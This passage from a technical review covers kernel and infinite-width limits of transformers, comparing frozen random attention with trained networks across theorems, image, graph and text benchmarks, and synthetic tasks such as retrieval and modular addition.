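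This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out tasks that need a lot of computation but does not guarantee success on tasks that need little. It also shows that computation is not the main obstacle for these graph problems. Davidovich and Ringel conjecture that the large eigenvalues of the kernel belong to rather simple functions of a few tokens. If so, the obstacle would be sample size, as it is for the product of $k$ tokens.

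### Training one layer alone

Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, proved a lower bound on the error that remains when training leaves part of the network fixed. Each of their tasks is a simple language defined by one symbol $s$ from an alphabet of $d$ symbols. The learner does not know $s$. A string of any length is labeled $+1$ if it contains $s$ and $-1$ otherwise.

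The network has one attention head and a linear output layer. A separate classification token attends to the string and gives symbol $i$ a score $\alpha_i$. If $\gamma_i$ is the total attention weight on all copies of symbol $i$, the output is $\sum_i\beta_i\gamma_i-1$, where the $\beta_i$ are the output weights. The network can represent each language as accurately as we like by giving $s$ a very high score and setting $\beta_s=2$ and all other output weights to 0.

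Training only one of the two layers fails for at least one symbol $s$. For any attention scores fixed in advance, even the best output weights leave a squared error above a positive constant for some $s$. The same is true of the best attention scores when the output weights are fixed. The constants do not depend on $d$, and the bounds hold for every training algorithm because they apply even to the best possible weights.

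With fixed attention, the contribution of $s$ is diluted in long strings. Under uniform attention, a single copy of $s$ among $m$ tokens gets a weight of $1/m$ and contributes $\beta_s/m$ to the output, but the correct contribution is 2 at every length. The head could give one symbol a very high score in advance, but it cannot do this for every symbol. With fixed output weights, the token in a one-token string has attention weight 1 whatever the scores are, so the output on the string "$i$" is $\beta_i-1$. Learning the language for $s$ requires $\beta_s=2$ and $\beta_i=0$ for every other symbol, and no fixed list of output weights meets this condition for two different choices of $s$.

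"Cannot learn" here means that the squared error does not approach zero. In an experiment with 50 symbols and 12,500 training strings, the network with only its output layer trained still classified 86 percent of test strings correctly. Accuracy was 50 percent, or chance, with only the attention trained and 100 percent with both layers trained.

The order of training also matters. Taking one gradient step on the attention from a uniform start, then fully training the output layer, provably fails for some $s$. Training succeeds if it takes one step on the output layer, then one on the attention, and then finishes training the output layer. The attention gets no useful training signal until the output weights carry some information about $s$.

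The result for fixed attention limits only narrow frozen transformers. Han and Ghoshdastidar extend it to at most $c\sqrt d$ heads, for some constant $c$ below 1, but they assume a cap on the size of the output weights and do not know how to remove it. With $d$ heads, one for each symbol, fixed attention is enough for the whole family of languages.

Enough random heads can do the same job. In the sharp limit, each head selects the symbol with the highest random score among those in the string. On average, one head in $d$ ranks $s$ above every other symbol, and such a head selects $s$ exactly when the string contains it. Roughly $d\log d$ random heads are therefore enough for every symbol to rank first in at least one head, or about 225 heads for 50 symbols. With infinitely many heads, the sharp kernel can express all $d$ languages, so the lower bound does not apply to it. But only a fraction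 $1/d$ of the heads is useful for any one language. A readout that uses only those heads has a squared norm proportional to $d$, so the number of examples that is sufficient under standard bounds grows with the size of the alphabet.

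## Kernel regression tested on images, text and graphs

The softmax kernel with the standard $\sqrt{d_{head}}$ scaling has no closed formula, so tests on real data either estimate it by random sampling or replace it with the kernel of a slightly different network, one that uses identity attention or divides scores by $d_{head}$. Nearly all published benchmarks of "attention kernels" use one of these replacement kernels, so they don't directly test the kernel of an ordinary frozen transformer.

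### Estimating the softmax kernel by sampling

Hron and colleagues tried the sampling approach on the photographs of CIFAR-10. They took 2,000 training and 4,000 validation images and shrank them from 32×32 to 8×8 pixels. The network had one convolutional layer, two softmax attention layers and a dense readout. They drew many random networks of this kind, averaged their kernels into an estimate $\hat K$ of the Gram matrix, and measured its relative distance from the theoretical matrix $K$:

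$$\frac{\|\hat K-K\|_F^2}{\|K\|_F^2}.$$

They tracked how this distance and the validation accuracy changed as they sampled more networks and made each one larger. Both changes matter, because averaging over more networks reduces the random error but can't remove the bias of small networks, whose ReLUs act on inaccurate similarities. To save memory, the number of heads grew only as the square root of the number of channels, so it was also small (16 heads for 256 channels). The theoretical matrix was itself an estimate that used 2,048 random draws for the softmax expectation, which makes the sampling error about 45 times smaller than for a single draw.

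The shrunken images have 36 positions after the convolution, while a full-size image has 1,024. Davidovich and Ringel estimate that the computation grows with the cube of the number of positions, so each kernel value would take about 23,000 times as many operations at full size. For the full dataset, Hron and colleagues used kernels with closed formulas.

### Images

Their main benchmark, from 2020, used all 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each network started with convolutional layers, which compute features for each pixel from the small patch around it. The attention networks had eight such layers. The regression target was 0.9 for the correct class and −0.1 for the other nine.

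The networks differ in what they do with the table $\kappa_{ab}$ of similarities between position $a$ of one image and position $b$ of the other. Flattening gives the readout separate weights for every position, so the kernel is the average of the entries $\kappa_{aa}$ and compares only matching positions. Global pooling averages the features over the whole image first, so the kernel is the average over all pairs $(a,b)$. Local pooling averages over neighbourhoods. The attention networks apply one attention layer and then flatten. These are the test accuracies in percent, with the pooling results taken from earlier work by Yu and co-workers:

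| After the convolutions | NNGP kernel | NTK |
|---|---|---|
| Flattening | 65.54 | 66.27 |
| Global pooling | 77.85 | 77.39 |
| Local pooling | 80.36 | 79.71 |
| Structured attention | 80.55 | 79.93 |
| Residual attention | 80.72 | 80.10 |

Both attention kernels use *structured positional encodings*. If every position has its own independent random vector, two adjacent pixels are as unrelated as two opposite corners. Hron and colleagues instead gave nearby positions similar vectors, with the similarity table

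$$R_{ab}=\rho\,\exp\!\big(-\varphi\,(r_h^2+r_v^2)\big),$$

where $r_h$ and $r_v$ are the horizontal and vertical distances between the pixels as fractions of the image's width and height. At $\rho=1$ and $\varphi=5$, neighbouring pixels have a similarity of 0.995, and pixels half an image width apart have 0.29.

The structured attention kernel uses the softmax with scores divided by $d_{head}$ and equal query and key matrices, so each position attends mostly to similar positions. Adding $R$ to the similarities makes each pixel attend to nearby pixels as well as those with similar content. With identity attention, independent position vectors do little more than add noise to the inputs.

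In preliminary tests with 2,000 training images, the kernels with structured encodings clearly beat plain attention. They also had layer normalisation, which the plain version lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encodings.

The residual attention kernel, which scored highest, has a simple formula:

$$\kappa_{ab}=\alpha\,\tilde\kappa_{ab}+(1-\alpha)\sum_{i,j}R_{ai}\,\tilde\kappa_{ij}\,R_{bj}.$$

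The layer's attention weights are the entries of $R$, which depend on the positions of the pixels and not on what the image contains. The layer is therefore a fixed blur with a skip connection around it, and unsurprisingly it performs about as well as local pooling. Its lead of 0.36 points, or 36 of the 10,000 test images, is smaller than the standard error of 0.4 points for an accuracy near 80 percent on a test set of this size. Attention improved on flattening by 15 points, but local pooling alone achieves nearly all of that gain. Adding more attention layers did not help significantly.

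The NNGP kernel, which corresponds to training only the readout, was 0.5 to 0.7 points more accurate than the NTK in every row except flattening, where it was 0.7 points less accurate. Hron and colleagues chose the attention settings that gave the best NNGP accuracy, which favours the NNGP in the last two rows. Still, the table gives no evidence that lazy training of the inner weights would help much on these images.

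The kernels did not predict whether identity or softmax attention would work better in finite networks. Hron and colleagues trained finite networks with four convolutional layers and one attention layer, and the best reached 79.6 percent validation accuracy with identity attention but only 71.7 percent with softmax. The best softmax kernel, however, was marginally ahead of the best identity kernel. Part of the discrepancy may come from the scaling, since the finite networks divided their attention scores by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$ and the softmax kernels divided theirs by $d_{head}$.

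### Graphs

In node classification, the data are a single graph, such as a network of papers that cite one another. Each node has features, a few nodes have labels, and the task is to predict the other nodes' labels. A graph convolution combines the features of each node's neighbours using fixed weights, whereas a graph attention network computes a score for each neighbour and derives the weights from these scores.

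Cobanoglu (2023), in *Infinite Width Graph Neural Networks for Node Regression/ Classification*, derived the NNGP kernel and the NTK of a simplified graph attention network, with the softmax replaced by a function that acts on each score separately. The attention NNGP kernel classified 79 percent of test papers correctly on the citation network Cora, compared with 83 percent for the graph convolution kernel. Both scored 71 percent on Citeseer and 78 percent on a Wikipedia dataset. The NTK versions scored within about a point of these. In predicting the traffic of Wikipedia pages, the attention kernels did worse than always predicting the average, while the convolution kernels did reasonably well.

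Computing the attention kernels was also slow, because it requires comparing pairs of edges as well as pairs of nodes. It took 10 minutes on Cora, compared with less than 2 seconds for the convolution kernels. On PubMed, a network of 19,717 papers, it took 25 hours even after Cobanoglu removed 90 percent of the edges. Training a finite graph attention network on PubMed took less than two minutes.

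Ayday, Yang and Ghoshdastidar, in *Gaussian Process Limit Reveals Structural Benefits of Graph Transformers*, describe their kernels as the first for graph transformers, although they include graph attention networks, for which Cobanoglu already had a kernel. Their derivation uses an edge-level kernel for the attention scores and a node-level kernel for the features. In a graph attention network, the score that node $a$ gives to neighbour $i$ is a sum of one term for each node. The covariance of the scores on edges $(a,i)$ and $(b,j)$ is therefore a sum too:

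$$K^{E}_{ai,bj}\propto K_{ab}+K_{ij}.$$

In Graphormer, where every node attends to every other, the covariance contains the product $K_{ab}K_{ij}$, as in an ordinary transformer, with positional information mixed into the similarities. It also contains an extra constant when the two pairs have the same relation, such as being the same number of steps apart. In both models, the node-level kernel then follows the layer rule for deep transformers, except that in a graph attention network the weighted sum of similarities runs only over the neighbours of $a$ and $b$, rather than over all nodes as in Graphormer.

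The advantage that Ayday and colleagues claim for attention concerns depth. Stacking many graph convolutions makes the features of all nodes alike (*oversmoothing*), much as rank collapse does with tokens. They analyse an idealised graph with two equal communities, in which two nodes are linked with probability $p$ inside a community and $q$ across communities. If nodes have similarity $x$ within a community and $y$ across communities, the contrast $r=(x-y)/(x+y)$ tells us how well the kernel separates the two. Each convolution multiplies $r$ by $\big((p-q)/(p+q)\big)^2$, so the contrast disappears with depth. For graph attention with raw scores as weights and no nonlinearity, their layer rule changes it to

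$$r\;\mapsto\;\frac{2(p^2-pq+q^2)\,r}{(p+q)^2+(p^2+q^2)\,r^2}.$$

At $p=5q$, each convolution multiplies the contrast by 0.44, while attention brings it to a stable value of 0.48. When links within communities are more common, attention preserves the contrast only if $p/q$ exceeds $2+\sqrt3\approx3.73$. Below that ratio the contrast still goes to zero, but more slowly. At $p=3q$, an attention layer leaves up to 87.5 percent of it and a convolution leaves 25 percent. (The explicit solution in the paper omits the $r^2$ term and so goes wrong at large depth, but it gives the same threshold.)

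This result depends on leaving out the softmax. Raw scores multiply the existing similarities, which can amplify differences between nodes, while softmax attention takes averages, which tend to remove them. The argument that Graphormer's kernel keeps the communities apart needs an even stronger assumption, that the positional table matches the table of link probabilities, so every layer receives the community structure as an input.

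The experiments used PubMed and Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia pages in which most links join pages of different classes. All the kernels had layer normalisation, and the attention kernels used raw scores. The convolution kernel lost accuracy as layers were added, while the graph attention kernel stayed stable. On Chameleon, the Graphormer kernel improved with depth when its positional encodings came from the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records the connections. But adding the same encodings to the other kernels reduced oversmoothing in all of them, including graph convolution, so this benefit does not require attention. Cobanoglu's convolution kernels also did at least as well as the attention kernels in classification without a deep network, and resistance to oversmoothing matters only for tasks that need many layers.

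Ayday and colleagues also tested a kernel for graphs with several types of edges, in which each head combines the types at random. On the citation dataset DBLP, with 800 labelled training nodes, the kernel reached 94.33 percent and the corresponding trained network 94.18 percent. On ACM, with 600 training nodes, the kernel reached 92.19 percent and the trained network 92.68 percent. These gaps amount to about 4 and 10 test nodes, so the fixed kernel did about as well as the trained network with this few labels.

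### Text

Hron and colleagues also ran what they describe as the first benchmark of simple NNGP kernels and NTKs on IMDb, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. They used 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, and cut or padded each to 1,000 tokens. They represented the tokens with 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, pretrained on 840 billion tokens of text, rather than with random embeddings.

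Averaging the word vectors of a review and fitting a linear readout gave 84.98 percent accuracy. Adding dense layers after the averaging raised the NNGP result to 85.82 percent, and adding an attention layer before the averaging raised it further to 86.09 percent. The NTK scored 85.80 percent without attention and 86.09 percent with it. Attention improved the NNGP result by 0.27 points, or 67 reviews, which is barely more than the standard error of 0.22 points. Hron and colleagues took the attention settings from preliminary work on CIFAR-10, so tuning them on text might have increased the gain.

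They suspected that good word vectors already contain much of what a better architecture would contribute. To check, they repeated the test on 3,200 training and 1,600 test reviews with two sets of vectors. The NNGP accuracies were as follows:

| Kernel | 300 dimensions, 840 billion tokens | 50 dimensions, 6 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging only | 83.81 | 73.00 |
| Averaging, then dense layers | 83.75 | 74.44 |
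| Convolution before averaging | 84.69 | 81.00 |
| Attention before averaging | 83.56 | 80.88 |

All four kernels are within about one point of each other with the better vectors, but with the poorer ones, combining information from different words before averaging adds more than six points. We can't credit this gain to attention, because convolution alone did just as well and the attention models in this smaller test could also contain up to eight convolutional layers. The NTK and NNGP results differ by at most 0.7 points.

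For comparison, Hron and colleagues cited 97.4 percent as the best result on IMDb at the time, but that figure was inflated by a bug. In *The Document Vectors Using Cosine Similarity Revisited*, Zhang and Arefyev (2022) found that the code joined representations of two different reviews with the same label, so an easy review could help the classifier with a hard one. Fixing the bug lowered the accuracy to 93.68 percent. In their tests, RoBERTa, a transformer trained on a large body of general text and then fine-tuned on the reviews, reached 95.79 percent.

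The attention kernel is still far behind, with more than three times RoBERTa's error rate. RoBERTa was pretrained, but that can't explain the whole gap, because simple features suited to text also beat the attention kernel on this task without any pretrained vectors. Zhang and Arefyev report 91.29 percent accuracy for a linear classifier on weighted n-gram counts (counts of words or short phrases).

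There appears to be no later benchmark of an attention kernel on language, and more recent studies of transformer kernels use synthetic sequences or graphs. The IMDb results therefore remain the main evidence on text. The task is to predict one label per review, and the full test uses a single attention layer on top of pretrained word vectors. The results show how well the architecture's built-in similarity measure suits a small labelled dataset. A language model, by contrast, has to predict a token at every position, using features it learned for that purpose.

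The number of pairs of training examples also makes kernel regression hard to extend to next-token prediction. The 25,000 training reviews form 312 million pairs, while the predictions in a text of one million tokens form 500 billion, and current language models train on trillions of tokens.

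## Experiments on finite transformers with frozen random weights

A real transformer has finite width and a limited number of heads, so its random features only approximate the kernel. Experiments with frozen weights can show how much this matters, but most train more than the readout. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) froze the attention and MLP layers and trained the input and output embeddings. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) froze only parts of the attention. *Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) compared frozen random layers with frozen pretrained ones. Guan and Bradic ran experiments on template tasks at different widths.

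| Experiment | Random and frozen | Trained | Tests the kernel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and Andreas, main runs | Attention and MLP layers | Token and position embeddings, readout | No |
| Zhong and Andreas, readout-only runs | Everything before the readout | Readout | Yes, at one width |
| Bektursun | Six transformer layers | Input encoder, adapter, external memory, output decoder | No |
| Dong and colleagues, Frozen-QK | Queries and keys | Everything else | No |
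| Dong and colleagues, MixiT | The matrix that mixes tokens | Everything else | No |
| Guan and Bradic | Unclear | Readout, apparently inner weights too | Doubtful |

The use of frozen random weights predates transformers. Around 2001, Jaeger and Maass and co-workers developed reservoir computing, in which a fixed random recurrent network processes a signal and only a linear readout is trained. In 2009, Jarrett and co-workers found that untrained convolutional features could rival trained ones on some image tasks. Among transformers, the Synthesizer and FNet replaced attention with fixed mixing and stayed competitive on certain benchmarks. Lu and co-workers then proposed that a frozen, pretrained GPT-2 could match a fine-tuned one on classification tasks outside language, but later work narrowed this claim by tuning the learning rates.

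### Training the readout alone

Zhong and Andreas used two-layer models of the GPT-2 type with width 1,024 and four tasks. Modular addition asks for $a+b$ modulo 199. In the retrieval task, the model reads up to 30 pairs of a marker and a value, then one of the markers again, and has to give its value. The other two tasks are adding two ten-digit numbers and deciding whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is balanced. These are the median test accuracies over ten random restarts, in percent:

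| Task | Readout only | Input embeddings only | Both | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.4 | 1.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Retrieval | 17.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Decimal addition | 27.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balanced parentheses | 92.3 | 100 | 100 | 92.3 |

The readout-only column is the most direct finite test of the kernel, and the results are poor. On the retrieval task, the readout reached 17.7 percent accuracy, while picking one of the listed values at random would give about 14 percent. The readout had learned which values occur in the string but hardly anything about which one belongs to the marker. Training used 10 million freshly generated examples, so a shortage of data can't explain the low accuracy. The 1,024 frozen features didn't contain the answer in a form that a linear readout could use.

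The scale of the random weights probably explains much of this. The query and key weights had a standard deviation of 0.02. After layer normalisation, a token vector of 1,024 numbers has length 32, so each entry of a query or key has a variance of $0.02^2\times1024\approx0.41$, and the score between two unrelated tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.41. A token whose score is one standard deviation above the mean gets only 1.5 times the attention weight of a token with the mean score. The frozen heads therefore come close to plain averaging, like the kernel at small $\beta$.

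A baseline that Zhong and Andreas ran for another purpose supports this explanation. In a narrower transformer, they replaced attention with an unweighted sum of all tokens so far. This model scored 17.7 percent on retrieval and 26.4 percent on decimal addition, almost the same as the readout-only network. It also scored 97.3 percent on parentheses, so the readout-only network's 92.3 percent on that task is little evidence about attention.

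On modular addition the readout fitted 47.9 percent of the training pairs, but its test accuracy was no better than chance. The kernel carries very little information about the sum because it depends only on which tokens match. For a test pair $(a,b)$, every training pair that shares exactly one number with it has a different sum. The pairs that share no number with it are all about equally similar to it, whatever their sums. Only the swapped pair $(b,a)$ is useful for predicting the answer, since it contains the same two numbers and has the same sum.

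These runs do not establish how the infinite-width limit behaves. Zhong and Andreas report readout-only results for one width and one scale, and a wider frozen network, or one with larger random scores, might do better at retrieval.

### Width and template tasks

Guan and Bradic varied the width from 64 to 4,096. One of their tasks is to tell strings of the form $\alpha\beta\alpha$ from strings of the form $\alpha\beta\beta$, where the test symbols never occur in training. With up to 2,048 training examples, the plain transformers failed to generalise at a wide range of widths. When Guan and Bradic added a multiple of the identity to the query-key product, the test error fell towards zero as the training set grew. This change, which Boix-Adserà and colleagues had proposed, makes a repeated symbol easier to detect.

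It is doubtful that these experiments kept the features frozen. The main text describes one-layer transformers with only the readout trained, but the appendix describes two layers and an optimiser with a separate parameter group for the query and key weights. That group would serve no purpose if those weights were frozen.

The kernel does not describe the improved models. The identity term enters the scores as $100\,\alpha_h$ times the inner products of the token vectors, where $\alpha_h$ is a trained number for each head that starts at zero. The modified network therefore starts with the same attention as the plain one, so its advantage can only come from training $\alpha_h$, which changes the features. Because of the factor 100, changing $\alpha_h$ by only 0.01 shifts the scores by the full inner products.

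The kernel formula does suggest why the plain models had trouble. Take the one-layer kernel and strings that end in #. For small $\beta$, the attention kernel between two strings with different letters is about $\frac1{16}+\frac{\gamma^2}4$. It is larger when both strings have the same template, but only by

$$\frac{\gamma^2\beta^4}{256}.$$

This difference arises because the two copies of a repeated letter always have the same score, so each gets slightly less attention on average than a letter that occurs once. Even at $\beta=\gamma=1$, where the formula is only roughly accurate, the difference is only 0.004, compared with a kernel value of 0.31. The kernel can in principle distinguish the templates, but only with a lot of data.

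Greater width would not have brought these networks to the limit either, because every model had only 16 heads. If a single head varies as much here as it did for "A #" and "B #" (standard deviation 0.24), 16 heads leave an error of 0.06 on each kernel value. That is 15 times the difference between the templates, although averaging over many training examples would reduce the error. A clean test would freeze all the inner weights and increase the number of heads along with the width.

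### Training the input embeddings

When Zhong and Andreas trained the input and output embeddings, the network solved all four tasks. For the parentheses task, they trained about 90,000 weights and left 25 million frozen. Training the input embeddings alone was enough for every task except modular addition. The main gain therefore comes from training the input embeddings, which a kernel model leaves fixed.

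Trained input embeddings take the network outside any fixed kernel because they change how similar the tokens are. With random embeddings, two different tokens have similarity 0 and the table of similarities between two strings is $XY^\top+\gamma^2I$. If training can move the embedding vectors $e_v$, the term $XY^\top$ becomes

$$XSY^\top,\qquad S_{uv}=\frac{e_u\cdot e_v}{d_{emb}},$$

and $S$ changes with every step of gradient descent. The attention scores and the Gram matrix change with it, and the output is no longer linear in the trained weights.

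The effect on attention can be very large. In a frozen head of dimension 64 with the weights described above, the score between two unrelated tokens has a magnitude of about 0.4, but a pair of vectors chosen to fit the head's query and key matrices can reach a score of about 50. The head can therefore go from near-uniform averaging to selecting a single token without any change to its random matrices. Zhong and Andreas found this kind of selective attention after training. In the retrieval task, one frozen head made each value attend to its marker, and a head in the next layer made the final marker attend to the right value. Together they form an induction head, as in fully trained models.

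For modular addition, training arranged the embeddings of the numbers in circles, another pattern found in fully trained networks. Numbers close to each other on a circle have similar vectors, so the network can use relations between numbers that the original kernel could not represent.

*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make a one-layer transformer whose weights are all random reproduce a Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which predicts by averaging known values, weighted by similarity.

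Even with good embeddings, a frozen random transformer needs to be wide. At width 16, the accuracy of the embedding-only models fell to 1.3 percent on modular addition (against 97.2 percent for fully trained models of the same width), 7.5 percent on retrieval (against 12.0), 26.6 percent on decimal addition (against 67.5) and 87.3 percent on parentheses (against 100). A narrow random network contains few useful computations for trained embeddings to exploit, while full training can create the ones a task needs.

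Zhong and Andreas explain the successes by *subspace selection*, in which training steers the vectors into a few directions where the random layers already compute something useful. In modular addition, ten directions accounted for 73 percent of the variance of the embeddings, compared with 42 percent in the fully trained model. Their appendix constructs solutions to all four tasks that need only a fixed number of dimensions, at most six for modular addition. The variance measurements alone are weak evidence, however, because on retrieval the variance was more concentrated in the fully trained model.

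They tested the idea more directly by training embeddings to make one random transformer imitate another. A frozen network of width 512 could imitate only much narrower or shallower targets, and its error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 32. This fits the explanation that random layers can provide small computations but not ones that use many dimensions at once.

Tasks that require storing many facts were hard for models with frozen random weights. In one task, models had to memorise random answers to 262,144 pairs of numbers. At width 128, the fully trained model got 80.5 percent right and the embedding-only model got 4.5 percent. The embedding-only model had fewer trained weights, but this explains only part of the difference, because its capacity per trained weight was also lower, at 0.41 bits compared with 2.88.

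The frozen transformers also did poorly at language modelling. On TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, embedding-only training at width 512 reached a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 for full training. These losses correspond to perplexities (the effective number of equally likely next tokens) of 14.0 and 3.9. A fully trained model of width 32, with a fourteenth as many trained weights, did about as well as the frozen one. The frozen model's stories were mostly grammatical and stayed on topic, but they made little sense.

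### Random layers compared with pretrained ones

Bektursun froze six trained layers from the middle of Gemma 4 31B, Google's language model, and trained an interface around them for tasks on bit strings. As a control, Bektursun put six random layers with the same width and number of heads into the same setup. In both cases the interface had about 6.1 million trained weights, including an external memory, so even the random version is far from a readout-only model.

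The tasks included copying a bit string, binary addition and Rule 90, a cellular automaton in which each new cell is 1 exactly when its two neighbours differ. The error is the share of wrong bits at length 30, which is longer than the training strings. Guessing gives an error of 0.5.

| Task | Frozen random, two seeds | Frozen pretrained | Small transformer, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.283 and 0.308 | 0.181 (6 seeds) | 0.068 |
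| Addition | 0.380 and 0.379 | 0.209 (3 seeds) | not reported |
| Rule 90 | 0.474 and 0.493 | 0.252 (2 seeds) | 0.164 |

The models with random layers learned something about copying and addition but almost nothing about Rule 90. Their error on Rule 90 was still 0.42 and 0.46 at length 10, where the models with pretrained layers made no errors, so length was not the main problem. The sizes of the gaps are uncertain because each task had only two seeds, but the random layers did worse in every comparison. The random layers also used the GPT-2 design, so the control changes some details of the architecture along with the weights.

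An earlier control used Gemma's architecture with random weights. Gemma omits the division by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$, so with a head dimension of 168 its attention scores are about 13 times as large as standard ones. Bektursun rejects this control because its random heads put nearly all their attention on one token. But the control had an error of 0.28 on Rule 90 at length 10, clearly better than the random network with standard scores. Rule 90 depends on two particular neighbours, so it may well benefit from heads that pick out single tokens. Results at one scale of random scores therefore do not carry over to others.

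The gap between random and pretrained layers also depends heavily on the task. In a simulated robot task with cubes, one random Gemma layer succeeded about 1 percent of the time and a pretrained one 60 percent. The 60 percent is an average over three seeds, two of which did well while the third fell to zero. In another robot task, the random layer succeeded 87 percent of the time and the pretrained one 97 percent.

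### Freezing only the attention

Dong and colleagues asked which parts of attention need training when the rest of the network is trained. Their Frozen-QK model keeps the query and key matrices at random values and trains everything else, which is about 92 percent of the weights in one setup. Its attention still depends on the input, because the frozen matrices act on vectors that the trained layers produce.

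MixiT goes further and replaces each attention matrix with a fixed random one, the same for every input. This matrix is the identity plus a random matrix with its column averages subtracted. The identity lets each token keep its own content, and subtracting the averages prevents the random part from pulling all tokens towards their average.

The second design, MixiT, also avoided a loss of accuracy as layers were added. When Dong and colleagues trained only the embeddings, as Zhong and Andreas had done, accuracy on decimal addition fell from 100 percent with 2 layers to 23.5 percent with 8 and 22.9 percent with 16, while MixiT stayed at 100 percent. They attribute the drop to rank collapse. Consistent with this, the covariance between the vectors of different tokens rose from 0.002 to 0.054 between 2 and 32 layers in the random network but stayed below 0.003 in MixiT. MixiT also trains its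 MLPs and value matrices, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new mixing matrix.

On other tasks, the two models differ most when a token has to find another token by its content. The table gives accuracies in percent:

| Task | All weights trained | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 100 | 97.0 | 11.2 |
| Repeated lookup (*k*-hop) | 99.99 | 96.7 | 48.6 |
| Decimal addition | 98.6 | 100 | 100 |
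| Modular addition | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balanced parentheses | 95.8 | 97.4 | 96.2 |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.6 | 90.9 | 92.6 |

In the *k*-hop task, the model finds the previous occurrence of the current token, moves to the token that followed it, and repeats this up to 16 times. MixiT cannot do such lookups because its mixing weights don't depend on where the matching token is. In Frozen-QK, the trained layers can shape the vectors so that random queries and keys produce the right scores. Dong and colleagues found an induction head in the retrieval model. Learned queries and keys still help with harder lookups, since Frozen-QK lost accuracy sooner than the fully trained model as the lists grew longer.

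The four remaining tasks do not need attention that depends on content. In decimal addition, the digits to combine are always at the same positions, and a random matrix gives different positions different weights. Zhong and Andreas's baseline weights all positions equally, which would explain why it failed at this task. Having many different random mixtures also helps with decimal addition. MixiT got only 34.7 percent with 16 heads, while the version in the table had 64. The sentiment of a review can often be judged from which words occur, and the number of heads made no difference on that task.

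Random queries and keys can therefore be enough for retrieval, but only if training can change the vectors they are computed from. In the readout-only runs, where those vectors were random too, accuracy was close to guessing. Dong and colleagues also prove that one layer with frozen queries and keys and enough heads can approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on earlier tokens. The theorem does not cover how much data the network needs to learn the function.

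Memorisation depends more on the MLPs. A small model with frozen MLPs memorised 19 percent of the random associations, compared with 69 percent for Frozen-QK, 67 percent for MixiT and 100 percent for full training. The model with frozen MLPs had about half as many trained weights, but it also stored less per trained weight, 1.13 bits against 2.25 for Frozen-QK.

Language modelling needs both lookup and stored knowledge. On Wikipedia text, the perplexity was 16 for the fully trained model, 22 for Frozen-QK and 42 for MixiT. On educational web pages, it was 21, 24 and 59. Frozen-QK's random queries and keys closed 69 percent of the loss gap between MixiT's fixed mixing and full training on Wikipedia, and 89 percent on the web pages. These were small models with a context of 256 tokens, so leaving queries and keys untrained could hurt performance more in longer contexts, where attention has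 to select from many more tokens.

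## What training the inner weights adds

Training only the readout can be enough for a symbolic task, but training every weight usually takes less data. Boix-Adserà and colleagues compared the two on distinguishing strings of the form $\alpha\beta\alpha$ from strings of the form $\alpha\beta\beta$. Their readout-only transformer had 64 heads per layer and was trained for 10,000 passes over the data. It learned to classify strings of new symbols, as their theorem predicts, but it needed more examples and more passes than a fully trained transformer. Starting with attention weights 8 or 64 times larger helped. We would expect this from the one-layer kernel, because the difference between the two templates grows like $\beta^4$ when the kernel's parameter $\beta$ is small.

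These results don't explain why full training does better. One plausible reason is that the fixed kernel averages over all heads equally, including those useless for the task.

### Weighting the heads to suit the task

In *Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory*, Tiberi, Mignacco and colleagues (2024) worked out how a network can learn to weight its heads. They define an *attention path* as a choice of one head in each layer, $\pi=(h_1,\dots,h_L)$. A network with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer has $H^L$ paths, so two layers of four heads give 16.

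Their network has attention layers and a linear readout but no MLPs, so its output is a sum over paths. Along path $\pi$, each chosen head in turn averages the tokens with its attention weights. Call the resulting vector $\xi^\pi(x)$. If the network has width $D$ and the input tokens have dimension $d_0$, the output is

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{H^L D\,d_0}}\sum_\pi V^\pi\,V^{(0)}\,\xi^\pi(x),$$

where $V^{(0)}$ projects the input to width $D$ and $V^\pi$ is the scaled product of the readout and the value matrices along the path. The queries and keys stay fixed, and all the other weights learn. Learning here is Bayesian: the weights start from a Gaussian prior, and the theory gives the prediction averaged over the posterior.

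Tiberi and colleagues let the number of examples $n$ and the width $D$ go to infinity together at a fixed ratio. The average prediction is then the familiar kernel ridge formula, with the kernel

$$K(x,x')=\frac{1}{H^L}\sum_{\pi,\pi'}U_{\pi\pi'}\,\frac{\xi^\pi(x)\cdot\xi^{\pi'}(x')}{d_0}.$$

Each term compares one path through the network on input $x$ with another path on input $x'$. Its weight $U_{\pi\pi'}$ is the posterior average of $V^\pi\cdot V^{\pi'}/D$, so it measures how large the learned weights are along a path and how strongly two paths are correlated.

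If the width goes to infinity while $n$ stays fixed, $U$ is the identity matrix. Every path then counts equally, and the terms that pair different paths vanish. With one layer, the kernel is then $K_H$, the kernel of a very wide frozen network with $H$ heads. Learning the value weights therefore does not change the average prediction in that limit.

When $n/D$ stays positive, $U$ depends on the labels. It minimises

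$$-\mathcal L(U)+\frac nD\cdot\frac1n\Big[\ln\det(K+\lambda I)+y^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y\Big].$$

The entropy $\mathcal L$ is largest when $U$ is the identity, so the first term pulls the kernel towards its infinite-width form. The expression in brackets is small when the labels are probable under a Gaussian process with kernel $K$. It favours kernels whose large eigenvalues belong to patterns that resemble the labels, and these kernels learn the task from few examples.

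The ratio of training examples to width, $n/D$, sets the balance between the two, so whether a network counts as wide depends on how much data it is trained on. With 100 examples, the ratio is 0.1 at width 1,000 and 10 at width 10. Language models train on trillions of tokens at widths of around ten thousand, so their $n/D$ is far from zero.

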